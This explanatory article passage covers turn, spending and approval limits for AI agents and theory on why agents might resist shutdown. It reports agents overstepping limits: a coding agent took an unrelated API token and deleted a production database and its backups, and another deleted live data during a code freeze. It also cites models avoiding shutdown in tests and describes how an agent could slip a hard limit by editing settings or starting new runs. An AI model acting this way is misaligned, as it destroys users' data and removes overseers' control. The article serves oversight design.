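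These results suggest counting the consecutive changes that nobody has read. Five runs of 30 turns, each building on the last, carry much the same risk as one run of 150 turns if no person or reliable check intervenes.

### Short runs or long ones

The argument for short runs with frequent review is that mistakes are easiest to fix before other work depends on them. *SlopCodeBench* and the experiments on repeated revision support this. But the argument holds only if the reviewer reads the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, most of the added reviews were approvals without comment, and reviewers tend to check less carefully as requests multiply. A few stops that a developer examines give more protection than many that they approve without reading.

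The case for long runs is that tests are faster and more consistent than people, so a developer should invest in good tests and set a high limit. *The End of Code Review* (2026) extends the argument to human review, proposing that several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, must agree before a change is merged. The paper also discusses the objection that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, whereas a model may silently approve. Another objection is that attackers can hide instructions to the reviewing agents in the code, a problem with no complete solution yet.

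The disagreement is about whether an automatic check can detect the most serious mistakes. Such checks exist for some tasks but not for others.

| Task | Better arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a library throughout a well-tested project | Long run, distant limit | The tests show whether each part still works |
| Making a page load within a set time | Long run, spending limit | Each attempt produces a measurement |
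| Throwaway prototype | Long run, low spending limit | Nobody will have to maintain the code |
| First version of software that others will extend | Short runs, with a review of the design | Tests don't show whether the code will be easy to extend |
| Login, payment or access rules | Short runs, with a security review | Code can pass its tests and still be unsafe |
| Old code with few tests | Short runs | Mistakes may stay hidden until customers find them |

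Long runs may also help less on old code. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, which was not distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

Many tasks need a short run followed by a long one. GitHub recommends making a detailed plan with Copilot and then switching to autopilot to carry it out, and Claude Code users already divide the decisions in this way. The online shop could have started its migration by giving the agent ten turns with read-only access to the database, which would have been enough to count the 1,300 orders without an account. The developers could then have decided how to treat these guest orders before giving the agent 40 turns to do the rest.

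## Limits and autonomy levels in companies

The online shop ran its migration on a test copy of the database, which its developers could delete. Agents in customer service, finance and IT operations usually work on live systems. They send money and messages to people outside the company, or change servers that customers are using, and their mistakes may be impossible to undo. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to fix, with one that emails outsiders. Companies also rarely have a test suite for this kind of work, since no program can check whether a refund was fair.

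### Limits on a refund agent

Suppose the same shop has an agent that answers refund requests. In a normal run of about six turns, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, issues the refund and writes a reply. The shop limits each run to 15 turns and 50 cents.

These limits would stop an agent that keeps retrying a broken order lookup, but not one that refunds $4,000 instead of $40 on its fourth turn, because that run is short and costs a few cents. The 50-cent budget covers only the cost of running the agent, so the shop also requires a person's approval for any refund above $100.

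If the agent misreads the returns policy and sends $95 to each of the 300 customers who write in that day, the shop still loses $28,500 without any run reaching a limit or needing approval. A cap of $2,000 a day across all runs would stop the agent after 21 refunds. The payment system has to keep the daily total, because a counter inside each run starts from zero.

| Mistake | Control that catches it |
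|---|---|
| Retries a broken lookup 60 times | Turn limit |
| Refunds $4,000 instead of $40 | Approval above $100 |
| Applies the wrong policy to everyone | Daily cap on refunds |
| Sends $60 to a bank account that didn't pay for the order | Approval for any new account |
| Refuses a refund that the shop owed | None of these |

Only complaints or spot checks would reveal the last mistake.

The company Terminal 3 sets this kind of money limit for its payroll agent. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a credential before each monthly run that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer (total base salaries plus a margin). Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

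### Runaway spending

In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports for Fortune that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught an agent that had wasted $1,000. He called the amount "not that much" but annoying for a single weekend. A $100 budget would have cut the loss by about 90% without depending on him to notice it.

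*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarizes news coverage of a costlier case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An unnamed financial company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

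The calls cost about $3.30 each, so a $50 budget would have ended the loop after about 15 calls. Churchill recommends both a budget and a cap on the rate of calls, but a rate cap would mainly have slowed the loss. With a cap of 60 calls a minute, the agent could still have spent about $12,000 in an hour. Neither control would have fully protected the transactions, because the agent could change live records from its first call. An agent that could only propose corrections would have wasted the money without changing any records.

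An Axios report, relayed by Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month*, gives by far the largest figure. An unnamed company spent roughly $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Limits on each run would not have capped the total, because it combined the use of a whole workforce. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the security company Forcepoint recommends a budget for each user, team and API key (the credential a program uses to call a paid service). Forcepoint sells security products, but its advice fits this case. It also notes that security teams rarely watch the bills and finance departments rarely look at how agents work, so each may assume the other would notice a problem.

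### Autonomy by type of tool and environment

Kubernetes is software that companies use to run programs across many servers. An agent that repairs a Kubernetes system can restart a program, change how many copies run, or delete it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes an architecture for these agents that assumes an attacker may have taken control of the model. The architecture sets the agent's autonomy according to the type of tool and whether the agent is working in development, staging (a rehearsal environment) or production (the live system).

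| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Act, such as restarting a program | Automatic | Notify | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a program | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

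Every tool that makes changes has an alternative that only proposes them, so most repairs can go through review and leave a history that makes them easy to reverse.

The agent does not connect directly to Kubernetes. It sends each request to a gateway, a separate program that checks the request's details as well as the name of the tool. The gateway can let the agent change the number of copies of a program but not set it to zero, which would switch the program off. Kubernetes then applies its own overlapping rules in case the gateway is misconfigured.

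Suppose an alert reports errors in the live checkout system and the agent proposes a restart. The gateway holds the request and shows the on-call engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. If the engineer approves, the approval is tied to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its arguments. Changing either produces a different hash, so the agent can't use permission to restart the checkout system to restart something else. The approval also expires, because somebody may have fixed the problem in the meantime.

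Coding tools tend to have looser approval rules. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, a case study in IMDA's framework, an engineer can permanently approve a shell command for a project, and the tool asks again if a later command looks suspicious. This reduces the number of prompts but relies on the tool to recognize suspicious commands. Limiting approval to exact matches avoids that reliance but gives the engineer more requests to read.

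Narasimha, an independent researcher, tests the design only by walking through four scenarios and reports no measurements, so we don't know how much it would slow repairs. He also acknowledges that rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise, and that having to approve actions causes fatigue.

Other companies set autonomy by type of task. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored every kind of IT request it receives on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

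Dayos defends the automatic group by saying that every action in it is reversible and that a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. But reversing an action may not undo its harm. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but somebody may already have spent two weeks reading confidential files.

### Circuit breakers and stop rules

In one of Narasimha's scenarios, a program keeps failing because of a database it depends on. The agent repeatedly restarts the program, which makes the outage worse. A turn limit may not help, since each new alert can start a new run with a full allowance of turns.

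Narasimha's answer is a circuit breaker, a program that blocks further action after repeated failures. It opens (that is, it blocks the agent) after several failed repairs of the same object, after the gateway has refused several requests, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that triggered the alert. It then hands the incident to a person. A simplified version, with an invented threshold of three, looks like this:

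```
after each repair of an object:
    wait for the object to settle
    if the alert has cleared:
        failed[object] = 0
    else:
        failed[object] = failed[object] + 1
    if failed[object] == 3:
        block further changes to the object
        hand the incident to a person
```

The count is kept per object, so a new run doesn't reset it. The handback is also informative, because three restarts that didn't help suggest that the cause lies elsewhere.

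The waiting time is hard to choose. If it is too short, the breaker counts a repair as a failure while the program is still starting up, and if it is too long, it prolongs the outage. This simple version also misses repeated restarts that each clear the alert for ten minutes, because every brief success resets the count to zero. To catch them, the company also needs a cap on changes per hour, and Narasimha's design includes a budget of this kind.

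*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must gather, the independent checks it must pass, its execution budget, how to introduce and undo a change, and what to record for auditors.

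In their example, a service slows down after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries and proposes a fix, such as switching off the new feature. Any change must pass policy checks and then goes first to a small part of the system, with conditions set in advance for undoing it.

A harness that enforced such a contract would have several reasons to stop, and the right response differs for each:

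- If the agent uses up its budget before it finds a cause, a person receives the evidence so far.
- If a check rejects the fix, a person receives the proposal and the reason for the rejection.
- If the small trial makes things worse, the harness first undoes the change and then hands over the incident.

Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop. This supports the distinction in Narasimha's table between reading and acting in production.

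### A rule for escalation

Many decisions should go to a person long before a budget runs out or a breaker opens. A common kind of rule looks like this:

```
hand the decision to a person if
    the agent's confidence is low, or
    nobody can undo the action, or
    the action costs more than a set amount
```

IMDA similarly suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for purchases above an amount that the user chooses. Each condition needs to trigger approval on its own, because if a company combined them into one score, an agent with high confidence could make an irreversible payment without asking.

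A company can calculate the refund amount above which a review is worth its cost. If a review takes $5 of somebody's time and the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, an unreviewed refund loses 5% of its value on average, so a review pays for itself above $100. If the agent gets only 2% wrong, the threshold is $250. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer catches every mistake, and both would double if the reviewer caught half.

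Confidence is the weakest of the three conditions. In the household games described earlier, calling for help whenever the fast model reported low confidence led to many more requests but no more solved tasks. A program can check an action's price and whether it is on a list of irreversible actions without querying the model.

An agent can also be confident because it is missing information. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes agents that help run recommendation systems in three of Tencent's businesses. The agents work inside fixed pipelines and make choices only at set points, such as which data table to refresh. An agent can propose overriding a setting, but an operator decides.

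The platform ran its tools 1,624 times over 78 days, and 78.6% of those runs succeeded, or about 84% counting runs that were correctly waiting for something. Ao and colleagues left the decision to the operator for two reasons. Some of the agents' diagnoses were coherent but broke business rules the agents couldn't see. Operators also had reasons nobody had written down for the agents, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. A confidence threshold wouldn't have caught either problem. The evidence on the approval step is thin, since it comes from a pilot of 16 runs over eight days.

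### Widening a limit on evidence

The software company GitLab advises its customers to increase an agent's autonomy in stages. An agent first makes suggestions, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone within limits while people handle exceptions. Before each step, the customer writes down the success rate and number of cases needed to justify it. If the customer chose the threshold after seeing the results, it would be tempted to pick one the agent had already passed.

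The number of cases needed is larger than most people would guess. Suppose the shop wants to raise the approval threshold for refunds from $100 to $250, provided the agent gets at most 2% of these decisions wrong. After 30 correct decisions in a row, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 9.5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the shop needs 149 decisions without a mistake, or 236 with one.

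Those decisions also have to resemble the ones the agent will make alone. A thousand correct refunds of $20 are weak evidence that the agent will handle $200 refunds correctly, since those may involve different products and attract more fraud. While people still approve the $200 refunds, the shop can collect better evidence by recording what the agent proposed and what the person decided. If the shop switches to a new model, it should start counting again. IMDA suggests that a model update may call for a full governance review.

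Success in these records can be misleading, though. GitLab treats frequent acceptance of an agent's output as evidence for giving it more autonomy, while IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign that people are approving by reflex. The shop can check for reflexive approval by having staff decide a random sample of refunds before they see the agent's proposal.

A company can also widen the conditions in which an agent works. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to fix problems and build central logging, and is extending the agents to other agencies and then to contractors.

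GitLab recommends regular reviews of why an agent that has passed its threshold hasn't yet been given more autonomy. These reviews may stop a cautious manager from delaying forever, but they only encourage increases in autonomy. *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the invoicing company Basware, argues that an agent's authority should be reduced when its accuracy falls, and that few deployment plans describe how to reduce it.

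The shop could set that rule in advance too. For example, it could return the threshold to $100 if checks find five or more mistakes in any 100 refunds. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would trigger this rule about once in 300 checks of 100 refunds, while one with an error rate of 8% would trigger it about nine times in ten.

### What the handback rate can show

GitLab also suggests tracking how often an agent stops and hands the work back, and whether the same kind of stop recurs. Recurring stops are the most useful to track. If a third of the refund agent's handbacks are about whether customers can return gift cards, the shop should write a rule about gift cards, which will reduce handbacks without changing the limits.

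The overall rate is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent hands back 5% of simple requests and 30% of complicated ones. If complicated requests grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises from 10% to 15%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. A broken tool or a new model could cause a similar rise.

GitLab advises reading a rising rate of requests for help as a sign that the system is correctly refusing to go beyond its evidence. That can be true when the agent itself decides to ask, but if the turn limit is stopping more runs, it only means that runs are getting longer. A company should therefore count separately the handbacks from the agent's questions, approval gates, circuit breakers and hard limits.

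A falling handback rate can hide a rise in wrong decisions. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a week and its handback rate drops from 12% to 6%, while the share of wrong decisions among the requests it finishes rises from 1% to 3%. The shop's staff have half as many handbacks to read, but wrong decisions increase from about 9 a week to 28. The handback rate counts only the runs that stopped, so the shop also has to check a sample of the finished ones to find these errors.

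### What official rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against automation bias, override or ignore its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and, according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk,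 but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

The article doesn't require a preset limit on steps, time or money. A stop button meets its wording, though it works only if somebody is there to press it. The closest the Act comes to requiring a limit is a passage in its recitals, the introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the passage calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A hard limit fits that description, but so do approval gates and restrictions on tools.

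Singapore's framework is guidance, and it is more specific about agents. It advises organizations to consider limiting an agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect. The limits on autonomy are fixed procedures for the agent to follow, and the framework doesn't call for a maximum number of steps. It favors limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. It gives rate limits on tool use as an example of a control, and suggests alerts when an agent makes too many repeated calls in a set time.

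Some of the companies in IMDA's case studies go further than the guidance. Terminal 3's ceiling on payroll is one example. Another is at Cyber Sierra, where an agent fills in security questionnaires and revises its answers after automatic checks. If an answer still fails after three rounds, the harness ends the attempt.

The framework also recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached, a situation that Article 14 leaves open. At the shop, a $180 refund request that arrived at midnight would wait until morning.

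## What a hard limit guarantees about safety and what it does not

A hard limit of 30 turns guarantees that the harness will not call the model a thirty-first time in that run. This holds even if the model is confused or is following an attacker's instructions, because an ordinary program counts the turns.

The guarantee fails if the agent can change the limit or get around it. A limit in a settings file that the agent can edit is no stronger than an instruction. An agent that can run shell commands might start a second agent or schedule a job for the next morning, and neither would count toward the limit. The agent's permissions therefore must not cover the harness, its settings or any way of starting new runs. Chen and colleagues met part of this requirement by keeping the budget in a program that the agent can't alter.

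Even a well-protected limit only restricts how much the agent does. It doesn't restrict how much harm one action can do.

### A database lost in one call

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that the agent did this in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The same call deleted the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

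SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes the steps that led to the deletion. Crane had given the agent a routine task in the staging environment, where mistakes should be harmless. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for its own fix without asking and found an API token in an unrelated file.

No practical limit would have prevented this loss. A turn limit would have had to stop the run within the first few turns, which would also have stopped most useful work, and one call costs too little to exhaust a budget. A token without delete permission would have prevented the loss, and backups that the call could not delete would have made it temporary.

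Fortune (2025) describes an earlier case in which a Replit agent reportedly deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, said it did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to make changes.

### How risk grows with the number of steps

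A limit can still make it less likely that an agent ever takes such an action. Suppose each step has at most probability p of causing serious harm, and the limit allows N steps. The chance that at least one step causes serious harm is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

```
P(serious harm in the run) <= p + p + ... + p = N x p
```

The sum can't understate the risk, whether or not the steps affect one another. It can overstate the risk, because it counts a run with two harmful steps twice.

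If the steps are independent and each has probability exactly p, there is an exact answer. One step is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N:

```
P(serious harm in the run) = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

With p = 0.001, or one chance in a thousand, the two formulas give:

| Steps | Upper bound, Np | Exact, if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
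| 50 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

A step here has to mean a tool call, because only tool calls affect the outside world. With a limit of 30 turns, the risk is 3% if each turn contains one call and 45% if each turn contains 20, since the run can then make 600 calls.

Lowering a limit from 500 steps to 50 reduces risk only in runs that would have gone past 50. A run that finishes on its own after 12 steps carries the risk of 12 steps under either limit. Over many runs, the average risk per run is at most p times the average number of steps taken, so a developer whose runs are mostly short has less to gain from a tighter limit.

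The probability of serious harm per step, p, is hard to know. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.001, a company would need about 3,000 steps in a row without serious harm and would have to be sure that it would have noticed any.

The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If the worst single action costs L, the expected loss per run is at most N × p × L. With 50 steps, p = 0.001 and a worst case of $50,000, this bound is $2,500. Cutting the limit to 10 steps reduces it to $500. Keeping 50 steps but restricting the agent's permissions so that no action can cost more than $500 reduces it to $25.

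### What breaks the calculation

The calculation gives the wrong risk if p is estimated from steps that don't represent the whole run. Suppose an agent spends 45 steps reading and editing, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and then five steps deploying the change, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The total risk is about 5.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the last five steps. A developer who estimated p from runs that ended at step 40 would predict a risk of 0.5% for a 50-step run, about a tenth of the true figure.

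Using the highest value of p for every step would give a bound of 50%, which is correct but useless. Adding each step's own probability gives 5.45%, close to the true risk. A limit of 45 steps would remove more than 90% of the risk in this example, but it would also stop the agent from delivering its work. An approval gate on the five risky steps would be more useful.

Twenty agents running at once with 50 steps each can take 1,000 steps in total, so a 4.9% risk of serious harm from each agent becomes a 63% risk that at least one causes it. Agents built on the same model with the same instructions are also likely to make the same mistakes. This can make a day without serious harm more likely than the formula suggests, but it can also lead several agents to cause serious harm on the same day.

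Restarts also add steps. If a program restarts a 50-step run nine times, the task can take 500 steps and the risk rises to 39%. A person who examines the work before each restart may lower the risk of the steps that follow, but only if they find what is wrong.

### Why an agent might resist a limit

A developer may have isolated the counter badly, so it matters whether an agent's goals give it a reason to look for a way around its limit.

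The classic argument is that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. Philosophers call self-preservation "instrumentally convergent" because it is useful for many different goals. Computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. By the same reasoning, an agent that reaches turn 30 with a database migration unfinished would be more likely to finish it with a thirty-first turn.

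Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs stronger premises than its supporters usually give. An agent may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes. Continuing to run would help with the migration but conflict with that goal, so the conclusion depends on how the agent weighs the two. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when he asks.

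A similar dispute concerns the formal theorems. A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects a better result from staying on will reliably act to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of a person's request to shut down, which is evidence that continuing may do damage and so should change what the agent expects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes another set of theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It objects, among other things, that we can't infer much about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favor.

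In tests that Thorstad reviews, some leading models avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, though clearer instructions removed most or all of this behavior.

Most of this theory concerns a person pressing an off switch at an unpredictable moment. A hard limit instead ends a single run at a point fixed in advance, and the same model can start another run a minute later. This probably gives an agent less reason to resist, unless it values finishing the current task above everything else.

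### Learning from interruptions

An agent could also learn to avoid being stopped without a general drive to survive. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* shows how this can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. Its designers wanted it to learn that outdoor work is more valuable, but the interruptions taught it the opposite. An agent could learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

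Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the agent learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm does this depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate toward different targets:

```
Q-learning: reward + discount x value of the best next action
Sarsa:      reward + discount x value of the next action actually taken
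```

During an interruption, the operator chooses the agent's action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimates and so learns that interruptions reduce its reward, while Q-learning leaves it out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns the behavior that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action it would have chosen itself.

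The proof for these two algorithms assumes a finite environment in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. It also assumes that the interruptions are partly random, at least at first. The designers must have given the agent the right rewards, so the result doesn't help with an agent whose goal is wrong.

The main objection is that today's agents learn differently. Developers commonly train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely the model is to produce each output. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, notes that these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, although a simple change sometimes fixes this.

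Orseau and Armstrong also say that scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution. The agent should then prepare for the interruption and not resist it. A hard limit that the agent knows about is an interruption of this kind.

### Learning with a known time limit

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train in fixed-length episodes. They distinguish tasks that end at the limit from tasks that have no natural end and are limited only for convenience in training.

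"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" argues that if a task really ends at the limit, the agent's input should include the remaining time. Otherwise, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, and it can't learn to treat them differently. In one of the paper's tests, an agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue. Waiting moves the car forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash.

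Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With ten steps left, an agent that waits reaches it 99.9% of the time. With one step left, waiting works 50% of the time and overtaking 80%. An agent that knows how much time is left can therefore learn to drive safely at first and take risks near the end. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, because it faced no penalty for falling over afterwards.

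If the limit exists only to make training easier, Pardo and colleagues recommend that, when time runs out, the learning algorithm add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned later, instead of counting that reward as zero. With this method, the one-legged robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

The two methods suggest a trade-off for hard limits, although the research wasn't about safety. An agent trained to assume that nothing counts after the limit has no reason to value time beyond it, but it also has no reason to leave things in order. If it could lengthen the episode and earn more reward in the extra steps, it might do so. An agent trained to act as if the work will continue doesn't rush or gamble, and it doesn't treat the cutoff as a loss to avoid. But it also won't prepare for the cutoff, and it may stop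 halfway through an edit.

A developer could combine the benefits by rewarding a run based on the state of the files and the database at whatever point it stops. It is unclear whether this would work for language models, since Pardo and colleagues tested only small simulated tasks.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an agent to welcome human control. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

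Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. A rational person would allow it in the first case and stop it in the second.

| Robot's choice | Average value to the person |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes and waits | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks the person may make mistakes, it does better by bypassing them.

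The result therefore depends on how reliable the person is. In the example, the robot should still wait for somebody who is wrong up to 46% of the time. But if it is 95% sure the action is good, it should wait only for somebody who is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the people who checked an agent's web research misjudged about a quarter of its answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive than in this simple example. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

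Developers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it then chooses badly among the actions it could propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, and a coding agent has many.

The result can also fail when the person and the AI have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the AI may then avoid shutdown even if both have the same goals and the person is rational. At a handback, they usually do have different information.

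In the off-switch game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent has less reason to accept a turn limit than to accept a person's decision. They contrast a person who presses the switch for a reason with a random event such as lightning, which carries no information about whether the action was good. A limit that stops a run at turn 30 is closer to lightning, because it stops good and bad work alike. But the decision then goes to a person. An agent like the one in the game would benefit from that, so it would have a reason to give the person an honest report.

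The strongest objection is that the game assumes much of what developers are trying to achieve, namely an agent that cares only about the person's interests and knows it may be wrong about them.

### Neutrality about how long a run lasts

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a safeguard meant to work even if an agent has the wrong goals. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does before shutdown. Thornley uses "prefers" to mean "reliably chooses", so an agent with no preference between a short trajectory and a long one picks between them at random.

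Real agents rarely choose the length of a trajectory directly, but take actions that make a longer or shorter one more likely. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and learns that people want to shut it down. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip now but would probably let it run for an extra step.

| | Agent allows shutdown | Agent resists shutdown |
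|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes early | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Shutdown comes one step later | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 in the first row and 3 rather than 2 in the second, so the agent allows it. Thornley calls this property Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

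Getting from no preference between lengths to Neutrality requires another premise, which Thornley explains with ice cream. If you don't care which flavor you get from a spin of a wheel, you won't pay the server a dollar to make one flavor more likely. He argues that any competent agent would behave this way. His proof then covers every situation in which the agent must give something up to resist shutdown, but not those in which it can resist without giving anything up.

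One objection is that somebody could exploit an agent with such gaps in its preferences by offering it a series of trades that leave it worse off, so the agent might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it.

Some evidence suggests that the training works. *Towards shutdownable agents* (updated October 2026) describes training four language models with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing the same length. The models then faced new questions in which they could accept a lower score on a task to influence when shutdown happened. They did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training, and 17 to 27 points less often in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little benefit. The tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so they don't show how an agent would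 behave over hundreds of turns with real tools.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents can be much less useful. He describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. The longer game lets the agent collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even if the extra coins are worth a thousand times as much. The tests in *Towards shutdownable agents* don't count this loss, because they score each agent against the best result for the length it chose. The paper acknowledges that total score would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but it uses the other measure because an agent that always chose the longer game would be liable to resist shutdown.

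The loss may be smaller under a hard limit because a person has already decided how long the run can last. A neutral agent would work as well as it could within its 30 turns, without using any of them to try to get more. But when ten more turns would be worthwhile, it might not use a turn to explain why.

### Bounded services and the case against full autonomy

These proposals are all attempts to make an agent that would accept being stopped. Another approach is to avoid building agents whose work has no natural end.

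*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that even very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time. One service might design a part, a second test the design and a third look for flaws in the test. Together they could do almost anything a single general agent could, but none would need long-term goals. A run with a clear task and a hard limit is a small example of such a service.

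A common reply is that people will connect the services, as the Ralph loop connects a coding agent's runs, because waiting for a person between tasks is slow. Supporters of Drexler's view can answer that the boundaries still help, because a person or a separate program can check the work at each one. That is true only if the check happens. A further difficulty, as in the PocketOS case, is that a small, well-defined task can still give the agent access to something irreplaceable.

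*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI agents into five levels by how much of the program the model controls, and argues for prohibiting the highest. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which tools to use and whether to continue. At the fifth, which the paper calls fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people have set.

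Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found that some benefits, such as efficiency, also grow, but found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

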